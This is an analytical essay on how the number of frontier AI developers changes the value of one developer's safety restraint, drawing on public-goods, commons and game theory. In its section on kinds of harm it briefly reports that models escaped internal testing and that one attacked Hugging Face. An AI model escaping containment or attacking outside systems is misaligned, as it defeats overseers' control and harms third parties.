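# How the number of frontier AI developers changes the value of one developer's safety restraint

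## What restraint means here and how many developers there are

Unilateral restraint in AI development means slowing down or taking burdensome precautions with no guarantee that rivals will do the same. It matters most among frontier developers, whose strongest models are the best in the world or close to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews dangers that include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and a loss of human control over AI systems. Any of these could hurt people who never chose to take the risk. A developer that holds back bears most of the burden itself, and how much danger it removes depends partly on how many other developers there are and what they do next.

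Suppose a frontier developer finishes a model in January, is concerned by its safety test results, and withholds the model until July while its rivals carry on.

The benefit of a delay depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from the model itself, for example because it sometimes works against its operators, six months of repair may remove it, and no rival can undo the repair, though rivals' own models may have the same problem. If the danger comes from what people could do with any model that capable, the delay only postpones it until another developer releases an equivalent. When a rival is two months behind, a six-month delay postpones the danger by two months. Rivals may also react by hurrying or by taking on the customers the cautious developer turned away. Displacement is the part of the restraint that these reactions cancel. The marginal effect is the change in the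 total probability of catastrophe after rivals have responded.

The developer's loss is easier to estimate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Three months later it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). As a rough estimate, suppose a six-month delay stopped that growth but drove no existing customers away. The company would forgo about $8 billion of revenue during the delay, and its run rate would then be about $32 billion below its old path until it caught up. Its bills would still come due, and the filing that gave the $81 billion figure also lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing.

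Some customers probably would leave. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. A frontier model released six months late may therefore have to compete with free models that are about as capable. Still, a developer can survive falling slightly behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when its models had lost ground to those of OpenAI and others. Growth had slowed sharply since the first quarter, when the run rate more than tripled, but it had not collapsed. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own.

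### Three quantities

People arguing about restraint tend to switch between three quantities. P is the probability of catastrophe if the developer carries on, and P′ is the probability if it holds back and its rivals have responded.

- The absolute fall in risk is P − P′.
- The share of total risk removed is (P − P′) / P.
- The developer's private gain or loss is S × (P − P′) − C, where S is what its owners and staff would themselves lose in a catastrophe and C is what the restraint costs them.

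The private formula does not include the share of the total that a developer can remove. A developer that can remove only a fiftieth of a large total may have as good a reason to act as one that can remove half of a smaller total, if the absolute reduction is the same. Being only a small part of the problem is therefore not by itself a reason to carry on.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a comparison of the two largest specialist developers, puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.2 trillion. If a catastrophe would wipe that out, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth about $12 billion to shareholders. This is more than the $8 billion of revenue forgone during the delay but less than the shortfall that would follow it. The comparison is crude, because revenue is not profit and shareholders also have lives to lose. But it suggests that the private net benefit of the delay could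 be positive or negative, depending on whether the delay lowers the risk by a whole percentage point or a hundredth of one.

The world has far more at stake than the developer, because nearly all of the benefit from that one point goes to people outside the company, who had no part in the decision and gave up nothing for it. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality. Because of it, a restraint can leave the developer worse off even when it makes the world as a whole much better off.

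Suppose each of n developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one of them halves its own chance by holding back. With two developers, the total risk falls from 3.96 to 2.98 percent, a drop of almost one percentage point, or about a quarter of the total. With ten developers, it falls from 18.3 to 17.5 percent. That drop is still about 0.8 of a percentage point, but it is less than a twentieth of the total.

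A developer's private gains and losses from restraint depend on the number of developers in a different way. When ten developers split a market, each has a smaller business than if there were two, so each gives up less revenue through restraint but also saves less. If both amounts shrink in proportion, the balance between them hardly changes. If a developer stays out of the market and nine rivals take a larger fraction of its customers than one rival would, the balance shifts against restraint.

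Other assumptions give different patterns. If developers split a fixed amount of risk between them, one developer's restraint removes less risk as the number of developers grows, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. If catastrophe follows as soon as anyone builds a certain capability, and rivals are sure to build it, one developer's restraint removes no risk, even if it has only one rival.

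### The game between developers

A lower risk of a shared catastrophe is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A related concept is the common-pool resource, a shared stock, such as a fishery, that each user depletes for all the others. The time defenders have to fix their systems before attackers get a new capability is roughly such a resource, since an early release by any one developer uses up some of it for everyone.

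Both lead to the same problem, which a game with two developers is enough to show. Suppose a developer gives up 3 units by practising restraint, and the resulting drop in shared risk is worth 2 units to each developer. Each cell gives developer A's result first and developer B's second.

| | B restrains | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A carries on** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

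If B restrains, A gets 1 by restraining too and 2 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −1 by restraining and 0 by carrying on. Either way, A gets one more by carrying on, and B faces the same payoffs. So both carry on and get 0, although both would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

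With ten developers and the same numbers, each would get 17 if all of them restrained (ten times 2, less 3). The gain from being the only one to carry on is still one unit, but a larger field means that more developers have to resist that temptation and that each loses more if they all give in. A rule that bound every developer to the same limit at once would get all ten to 17 without any of them having to go first.

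The result depends on the values 3 and 2. If a developer gave up only 1 by restraining itself, restraint would be its best choice whatever the others did, even without rules or trust. Many disagreements about voluntary caution in AI are about which of these games the developers are playing, and whether adding or removing a developer changes the payoffs.

### Counting developers

The simplest measure is the nominal count, which is the number of organisations. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

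Most of those 47 are small or well behind, but a nominal count gives each of them the same weight as the leader. The effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the developers' squared shares, corrects for this. For four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. One divided by 0.30 is 3.3, so the four are about as concentrated as 3.3 equal developers. The sum of squares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities quote on a scale up to 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits the economist Morris Adelman with proposing in 1969 that its reciprocal be read as a number of equal firms.

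The effective number has also risen, though far less steeply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that in the market for running language models on customers' behalf, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which raised the effective number from 2.2 to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent over the same period. The paper calls the present market "moderately concentrated", which fits the threshold American agencies used before 2023, but the market is still highly concentrated under their current threshold of 1,800.

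The number of developers depends on how their shares are measured. Akimitsu calculates it from usage and from the number of models each organisation released, and the second method gives a number more than twice as high. The usage data come from a single platform, OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models drew about two thirds of the activity in July 2026, so they are a doubtful guide to the whole market. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) weights firms by their number of business relationships and gets a still higher number, but predicts that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

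| What the count covers | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for reasoning and coding | April 2026 | 47 | OECD |
| Effective number, by business relationships | 2026 | 27.6 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| Effective number, by models released | 2025 | about 20 | Akimitsu |
| Companies that issued or updated a frontier safety framework | 2025 | 12 | Bengio and colleagues |
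| Effective number, by usage on one platform | July 2026 | at most 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Developers with the best model at some price | April 2026 | 8 | OECD |
| Effective number, by market share | early 2026 | 4.8 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Developers within about four points of the top capability score | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |

The OECD's count of developers rose from 2 to 8 in three years, but it can include developers that don't lead in ability. A developer qualifies with a cheap, middling model if no better model is sold at that price, and developers typically stay in the count for only a few months.

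Capability scores are the best evidence of how many developers are at the very front. In May 2026 the top models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping margins of error. The best Chinese model scored just under 152. By late November Parekh was describing the frontier as a race between only Anthropic and OpenAI, level at 174 points each. A week later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also counted two developers, but described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than the last), which suggests that the two are Anthropic and Google. Because the commentators apparently disagree about which two developers lead, their agreement on the number is weak evidence for it. A range of two to four developers seems fair.

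### Which count fits which danger

Competition is most likely to make a developer careless when its rivals are close enough to overtake it. A company two years behind puts little pressure on anyone's testing schedule, so a rival's distance from the frontier matters more here than its size. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Whether seven months counts as close depends on how long the leader plans to delay. A rival that far behind would still be well back after a three-week pause but would nearly catch up during a six-month one.

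For misuse, the count must include many more developers, because any developer that has reached a given capability can supply it, even after the frontier has moved on. The number of developers with a fixed capability therefore mostly rises over time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. Nine months later, at least five other developers had a model that scored 150 or higher: Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. A sixth, Z.ai, was less than a tenth of a point short.

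Because Moonshot's model was open-weight, the number that matters is how many people have a copy, rather than how many developers there are. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can do any of this once the weights are public. Users can also strip out the safeguards.

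AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. On its tests of hacking ability, the lag was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, its US government counterpart, likewise judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing. Models that far behind can already do damage. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

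## How separate risks combine into a shared one

How much danger one developer can remove depends on how many developers there are and how their separate risks combine. The calculation is simplest if we assume that rivals don't change their behaviour, which leaves displacement aside.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to economists' long-held assumption that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule the supply equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. If the builders all strengthen a single wall, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If the city has several walls, its safety depends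 on the highest one.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the same rules to AI. Its example of a sum is the joint development of standards for assessing safety, which takes broad participation. Unsafe development is a weakest-link problem, since it can endanger everyone wherever it happens. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified) would be a best shot, because one success could serve everyone.

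Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that is already more careful than some rival removes no risk by becoming more careful. The least careful developer can reduce the risk, but only until it matches the next least careful. If three developers have care levels of 2, 5 and 8, and the worst improves from 2 to 8, the shared level rises only to 5. A larger field is also more likely to include a very careless developer. Varian finds that when people differ in how burdensome they find effort, and each chooses how much to make, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, while a system that depends on the sum of their efforts becomes more reliable.

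Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight for its rank, and adds the results. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three developers above would have a shared level of 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5. An extra unit of care from the least careful developer would raise that level by 1, while an extra unit from the most careful would raise it by ¼. Cornes (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker link".

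Harm may also rise sharply past a threshold. Security teams might keep up with the software flaws that two developers' models expose in a month, but not with those from three. The first two releases would then do little harm, and the third would do a great deal.

### Independent risks

Suppose each of n developers has a probability r of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. (This and the other worked examples are illustrative arithmetic with made-up probabilities, except where a named source supplies the numbers.) The world escapes only if all n developers avoid a catastrophe, which has a probability of (1 − r)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If one developer cuts its own risk to zero, only n − 1 sources of risk remain, and the total falls by

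r(1 − r)^(n−1)

Here r is the chance that this developer would have caused a catastrophe, and (1 − r)^(n−1) is the chance that none of the other n − 1 developers would have caused one. The results for r = 5 percent are as follows.

| Developers | Total risk | Percentage points one developer can remove | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.8 | 49% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.1 | 18% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.2 | 8% |

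As in the earlier example with risks of 2 percent, the share shrinks much faster than the absolute effect. When the number of developers rises from two to ten, the share falls by more than four fifths and the absolute effect by only a third. The share falls mostly because the total grows.

Developers also differ in how dangerous they are. If four rivals each carry a 5 percent risk, a developer whose own risk is 1 percent can remove 0.8 percentage points of the shared risk by holding back, and one whose risk is 10 percent can remove 8.1. If the developers most willing to hold back also have the safest models, voluntary restraint will remove less risk than the average figures suggest.

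The absolute effect stays this large only when each developer's risk is small. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers who all lose everything if any one of them causes a catastrophe. The illustrative total risk at full speed is 75 percent, which implies 37 percent per developer. If one of them became perfectly safe, the total would fall by 15 points, to 60 percent. With ten such developers, the drop would be only 0.6 of a point, because at least one of the other nine would almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. So when there are many developers, people who think AI development is extremely dangerous have more reason to doubt what one developer can achieve than people who think it is moderately dangerous.

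Independence is also a strong assumption. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each developer's risk of roughly 5 percent combines a 3 percent chance that a technique they all rely on fails everywhere with a 2 percent chance of a separate mistake. One developer's restraint then lowers the total risk by only 1.9, 1.8 and 1.6 percentage points in fields of two, five and ten, because the other developers still rely on the shared technique.

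### A fixed amount of risk

The calculation above assumes that each new developer brings a new risk. Alternatively, the developers might divide a fixed total risk equally. If ten thousand people want to misuse a model and each is a customer of one developer, a new developer splits the same group into smaller parts. With n developers, one developer's restraint then removes 1/n of the total. If the total risk is 20 percent, restraint removes 10 percentage points with two developers, 4 with five and 2 with ten, so the absolute effect shrinks as fast as the share.

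Gan's main model assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same however many developers there are, with each carrying an equal share. An alternative version gives each developer a fixed hazard, so a newcomer adds to the total. Gan chose the fixed total to isolate the effect of competition on behaviour, and says that this assumption does not estimate how much physical risk a real additional developer would bring. The choice between the two assumptions matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to hold back in a crowded field, and no measurement yet shows which is correct.

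### When one release is enough

For some dangers, the first developer to release a certain kind of model creates almost all of the danger. One developer's restraint then helps only if every other developer also holds back. In that case the developer is pivotal, meaning its choice alone decides the outcome. If each of its n − 1 rivals independently releases with probability p, the chance of being pivotal is (1 − p)^(n−1).

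| Chance that each rival releases | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

The formula for independent risks contains the same expression, with r in place of p. In both cases, a developer's restraint matters only if nobody else does the damage. But a developer seldom causes a catastrophe by accident and may well choose to release a model. With ten times as many developers, one developer's restraint can therefore still reduce the risk of an accident, while it may have almost no effect on whether a model is released.

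In the table, restraint looks hopeless in a large field when p is one half because rivals decide separately. If a government warning or an alarming test result would instead sway them all together, either all of them would hold back or all would release. If each outcome has a probability of one half, a developer is pivotal half the time, whether it has one rival or nine.

When harm occurs only above a threshold, additional developers can make restraint more valuable. If it takes three releases to cause the harm, one developer's restraint prevents it only when exactly two rivals release. If each rival's probability of releasing, p, is one half, the chance of this is zero in a field of two developers, 25 percent in a field of three, 38 percent in a field of five and 7 percent in a field of ten. The chance rises at first because more rivals make it more likely that two will release, then falls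 because in a large field the rivals usually reach the threshold on their own.

### The unilateralist's curse

The chance that some developer releases a harmful model can be high even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for the world but do not know the action's true value. Each estimates it with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is in fact harmful, the most optimistic member decides the outcome, and that member is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

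In the paper's main example, the action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. By the same calculation, a developer that correctly holds back would prevent the action only if every other developer also held back, which would happen 84 percent of the time in a field of two, 50 percent in a field of five and 21 percent in a field of ten.

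Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do so. First, people can pool their information and discuss it. Second, if that is impractical or they still disagree, each can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Bidders at auctions make the same adjustment when they bid below their own estimate, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. Third, people can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, for example by following existing rules or holding a majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar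 conference in February 1975.

The auction-style adjustment can work well without communication. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, four people should each act only if they estimate the action's value at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero. This cuts the chance that somebody takes an action whose true value is −1 from about 50 to 9 percent. The chance that somebody takes an action whose true value is +1 falls only from almost 100 to 94 percent, because just one member of the group needs to act.

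The main objection is that much past progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and also that Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by a critic, emphasizes this concession. In response to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly corrected for it. This is reasonable, but it makes the case for conformity depend on whether a field already discourages people from acting alone. Commercial AI development rewards going first, so its developers seem unlikely to defer too much.

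The model fits AI only in part. Developers have commercial reasons to release, which makes p higher than honest error alone would. They also read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap, and a tenth developer adds less danger than a tenth independent judge would. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never built the capability because they thought it dangerous. An AI developer that stayed behind the frontier for safety reasons would have no vote.

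The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent. If a joint pause takes effect only once every developer signs, one developer that underestimates the pause's benefits can block it, and each additional developer is another that could do so.

### Publishing a safety method

A developer can also lower the total risk by finding and publishing a better safety method. Suppose a method halves a developer's 5 percent risk. If its inventor keeps it secret, the total risk falls by 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6 percentage points in fields of two, five and ten developers. If the inventor publishes it and everyone adopts it, the total falls by 4.8, 10.7 and 17.8 points. Publication lowers the total more in a larger field because more developers use the method.

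Publishing a method is different from holding back. A developer can publish a method without delaying a model, or pause for six months and have nothing to publish. A developer that stays at the frontier may even be more likely to find the method, so the benefits of publication are not by themselves a reason to slow down.

A developer's search for safety methods does not necessarily become more valuable as the field grows, because another developer may find the same method. If each developer has an independent 20 percent chance of finding the method above and would publish it, the chance that a given developer is the only one to find it is 16, 8 and 3 percent in fields of two, five and ten. Its search then lowers the total risk by an average of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 points. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply public goods more severely under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution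 counts, than when contributions are added together.

Some safety methods also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which could help with oversight and also with building riskier applications. They think developers can share testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident response plans with little danger of this kind. Methods that make models more reliable, or that use AI to supervise AI, are harder to separate from general progress. If such a method halves the danger of each model but leads every developer to build twice as many, publishing it barely reduces the total danger.

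### Three kinds of harm

Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, comes closest to the weakest-link rule. A thief who wants a certain capability can steal it from whichever developer guards it worst. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from RAND, a research institute. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. If only one company reached level 5, a government could still target the other's model, so the improvement would do little to contain any capability that both models had. Better security does more for a developer with a clear lead, because thieves can't get its newest capabilities from anyone else.

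Thieves do not always stop at the easiest target, though. Capabilities can also leak through distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four different developers. This suggests that one source was not enough, although different firms may simply have picked different targets. Distillation therefore looks more like a weaker-link case, in which the worst-guarded developer matters most but each extra leak adds to the risk.

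Loss-of-control risks are better treated as independent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from internal testing, and that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. One developer's failure was enough to cause that attack, and greater caution at Google or Meta would not have stopped it. If a developer prevents such an escape, its rivals will not necessarily recreate the risk, so its effort keeps most of its absolute value when there are more developers. But two companies having the same kind of failure is some evidence of shared weaknesses, which would reduce what either could achieve alone.

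The attack also shows that withholding a model from the public does not always prevent harm, because this model did its damage before release. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026), an expert likewise said that events inside frontier companies now affect everyone outside them. To lower this risk, a developer has to be careful about what it trains and how it runs its tests.

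Misuse of a widely held capability is the clearest case in which one release is enough to create the shared risk. A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model that will provide it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes open-weight models as easier to manipulate. Once someone releases an open-weight model with the capability, p is effectively 1, and another developer's refusal to offer it prevents very little misuse, though it may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves.

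## When rivals fill the gap: public goods and commons theory

The calculations so far assume that rivals carry on as before when one developer holds back. But rivals may take its customers, and those that worry about the danger may relax their own precautions a little because another developer is already reducing it. Economists have modeled both reactions, mostly for charities, markets and fisheries, and the strength of each depends heavily on the number of participants.

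In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when members of a group each choose how much to contribute to a shared benefit, larger groups fall further short of the amount that would be best for their members and also provide less in total. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed the claim that larger groups provide less in total. Each member may contribute less as the group grows, but the total can still rise because more people are contributing.

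Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, called Olson's group-size argument either tautological or wrong. Their main reason was jointness of supply, the degree to which one person can enjoy a good without leaving less of it for others. Olson's argument suits a good like cake, which more people can share only by taking smaller slices, but it doesn't suit a lower risk of catastrophe well, because protecting eight billion people from a shared disaster need not cost more than protecting eight.

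### A model of voluntary giving

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out the standard model in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Each person divides an income between private spending and a gift to a public good, and cares about the total supply of that good but not about who paid for it. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists results that surprised economists at the time. If a government taxes the givers and spends the money on the same good, they cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. If it moves income from one giver to another, the total supply does not change. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) adds the condition that nobody may lose more income than they were giving. In this model, a modest levy on AI developers to fund shared safety research would replace research they were already funding.

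Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, work through an example with equal weights on private spending and the public good. A person's satisfaction is private spending multiplied by the total of everyone's gifts. If each person has an income of 100, the others give H in total and this person gives g, the result is

(100 − g) × (H + g)

The two brackets add to 100 + H, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each person gives until private spending equals the total supply, G, making each gift 100 − G. With n identical people, G = n(100 − G), so G = 100n / (n + 1). The group would do best if everyone gave 50.

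| People | Each gives | Total | Best total for the group | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 100 | 67% |
| 5 | 17 | 83 | 250 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 500 | 18% |

Chamberlin's reply holds here, since the total rises with the size of the group. But Olson was right that the shortfall grows too, because the good is worth more when more people benefit from it, and each giver still counts only their own benefit.

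The same rule shows what happens when one person decides to do more. If one of the ten gives an extra 10 units, the other nine each cut their gifts by 1, and the total rises by only 1. The general result follows from writing the total as the determined giver's gift, g₁, plus what the others give:

G = g₁ + (n − 1)(100 − G), so nG = g₁ + 100(n − 1)

One extra unit of g₁ therefore raises G by 1/n, and the others withdraw the remaining (n − 1)/n, which is the simplest form of displacement. Cornes and Hartley find a slightly smaller increase in G, 1/(n + 1), when a giver receives an extra unit of income and chooses how much of it to give. That case is closer to a grant for safety work than to a firm commitment.

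Providing the public good more efficiently can be a disadvantage. In a four-person version of the example, with incomes of 1 and equal costs, everyone has a satisfaction of 0.64. If one person finds a way to provide the good at half the cost, the other three stop giving. The total supply rises from 0.8 to 1 and the three free riders' satisfaction rises to 1, but the efficient giver's falls to 0.5. A developer that became much better at safety research could likewise end up doing all of it while its rivals benefited.

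Having one person commit first doesn't raise total contributions either. If two people each have an income of 100 and one can make a binding commitment before the other, that person will commit to giving nothing. The other will then give 50, so the total will be 50 instead of 67, and the first person's satisfaction will be 5,000 instead of 4,444. In this model, a developer that can commit first has a selfish reason to commit to less restraint.

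### Why people give anyway

The prediction is starker when people in a large group differ in income and in how much they care. Someone with an income of 85 would still give a little alongside five people with incomes of 100, but nothing alongside ten, because the ten already supply 91 between them. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Giving to real charities looks nothing like this, so Andreoni concluded that people must also have other reasons to give.

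Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, named some of these motives: social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the "warm glow" of having given. A donor who wants the glow can't get it from someone else's gift, so other people's gifts displace less of the donor's own giving. The size of this effect depends on how common such donors are. According to *Andreoni-McGuire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving*, displacement in a large economy is complete if every donor would stop giving once the total was high enough, and zero if a substantial fraction would never stop. In an experiment by Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), displacement was weaker when the charity was already providing more. This supports a mixture of motives, since concern for the cause should fade as the charity provides more, while the desire for the glow remains.

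AI developers also differ from ordinary donors because they create much of the danger themselves. Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, modelled people who give partly to make up for harm they cause, such as travellers who buy carbon offsets. In the model, their average gift does not fall to zero in a large group. A developer that feels responsible for its own models may behave the same way.

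Displacement is also limited because a rival that already does the bare minimum cannot do less. The n in the formula therefore counts only developers who contribute by choice. If three of ten developers do safety research beyond what laws and customers demand, an extra unit from one of them raises the total by a third of a unit. Through this mechanism, a careful developer's extra effort mostly displaces the efforts of other careful developers.

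### Shared resources and markets

Customers are easier to replace than concern for the public. In 1838, the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out how sellers of the same product respond to one another's output. In the simplest case, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. Let A be the price at which the first unit sells minus the cost of making a unit, and let X be the total number of units sold. A seller of x units then earns x(A − X).

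Selling one more unit brings in about A − X, but it also lowers the price of the x units the seller was already selling, which reduces revenue by about x. The seller stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, so x = A − X. This is the rule for gifts with A in place of 100, so if one seller cuts back, rivals again replace (n − 1)/n of the cut.

With three sellers and A = 48, each sells 12 units, for a total of 36. If one withdraws, the other two expand from 12 to 16 units each, and the total falls only to 32. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sellers, with A set so that each starts with 12 units.

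| Sellers | Total before | Total after one withdraws | Net fall | Share of the total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 25% |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 4 | 11% |
| 6 | 72 | 70 | 2 | 3% |

If harm is proportional to use, half of the benefit of a developer's restraint remains after its rivals expand when it has one rival, and a sixth remains when it has five. The table overstates the benefit of restraint in crowded markets because, in the table, the market grows with the number of sellers. In a market of fixed size, each seller would also be smaller and have less to withdraw. In the three-seller case, the seller that leaves gives up a profit of 144, and the profit of each of the other two rises from 144 to 256.

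The same algebra applies to fisheries. In the model that H. Scott Gordon and Milner Schaefer developed in the 1950s, more fishing leaves a smaller stock, so the catch per day at sea falls linearly as total fishing rises. If one of six equal fleets gives up 12 days at sea, the others fish more in response, and total fishing falls by only 2 days. If anyone may enter, new boats keep arriving until the last one barely breaks even. Total fishing then depends on costs and the price of fish, so a captain who stays at home has no lasting effect on it. Frontier AI is far from open to all because so few organisations can pay to develop it, but the market for models a few months behind the frontier is closer to an open fishery.

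Climate policy lets us compare the theory with evidence. Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. With ten equal countries, the formula would put it at 90 percent, but the estimates are much lower. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and reported a range of about 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan instead examined actual trade flows in a 2019 study. They found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad, though permits were cheap at the time and many firms got them free.

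Leakage is low partly because power stations, homes and cars stay where they are when a government taxes carbon, whereas a customer can switch to another company's AI model in an afternoon. The climate figures therefore probably understate displacement in AI, at least for ordinary commercial use, but they also show how much the simple formula can overestimate displacement.

Michael Hoel showed in a 1991 paper that a country that cuts emissions on its own before negotiations may weaken its bargaining position, and that total emissions can rise as a result. Ley cites the paper as an application of the giving model.

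### When the gap stays open

Rivals can fill the gap only if they have enough chips and researchers. In the three-seller example, if each rival has enough spare chips for just one more unit, a cut of 12 leaves a net fall of 10 instead of 4. If the cautious developer leases its own chips to rivals, it removes the shortage that was holding them back. A developer with long purchase contracts, like those in Anthropic's filing, would still control its hardware during a pause and could use it for safety testing. Researchers are harder to keep, since those who dislike the pause can join a competitor. Given enough time, rivals can also order chips and hire people, so they will probably make up a smaller share of the output lost in a three-week pause than in a year-long one.

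Rivals may also slow down when the leader does. In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) proposed that people feel obliged to contribute to a public good when others are contributing, which is the opposite of the offsetting in the model above. If the leader cut by 12 and each of the two rivals responded by cutting 3, the total would fall by 18.

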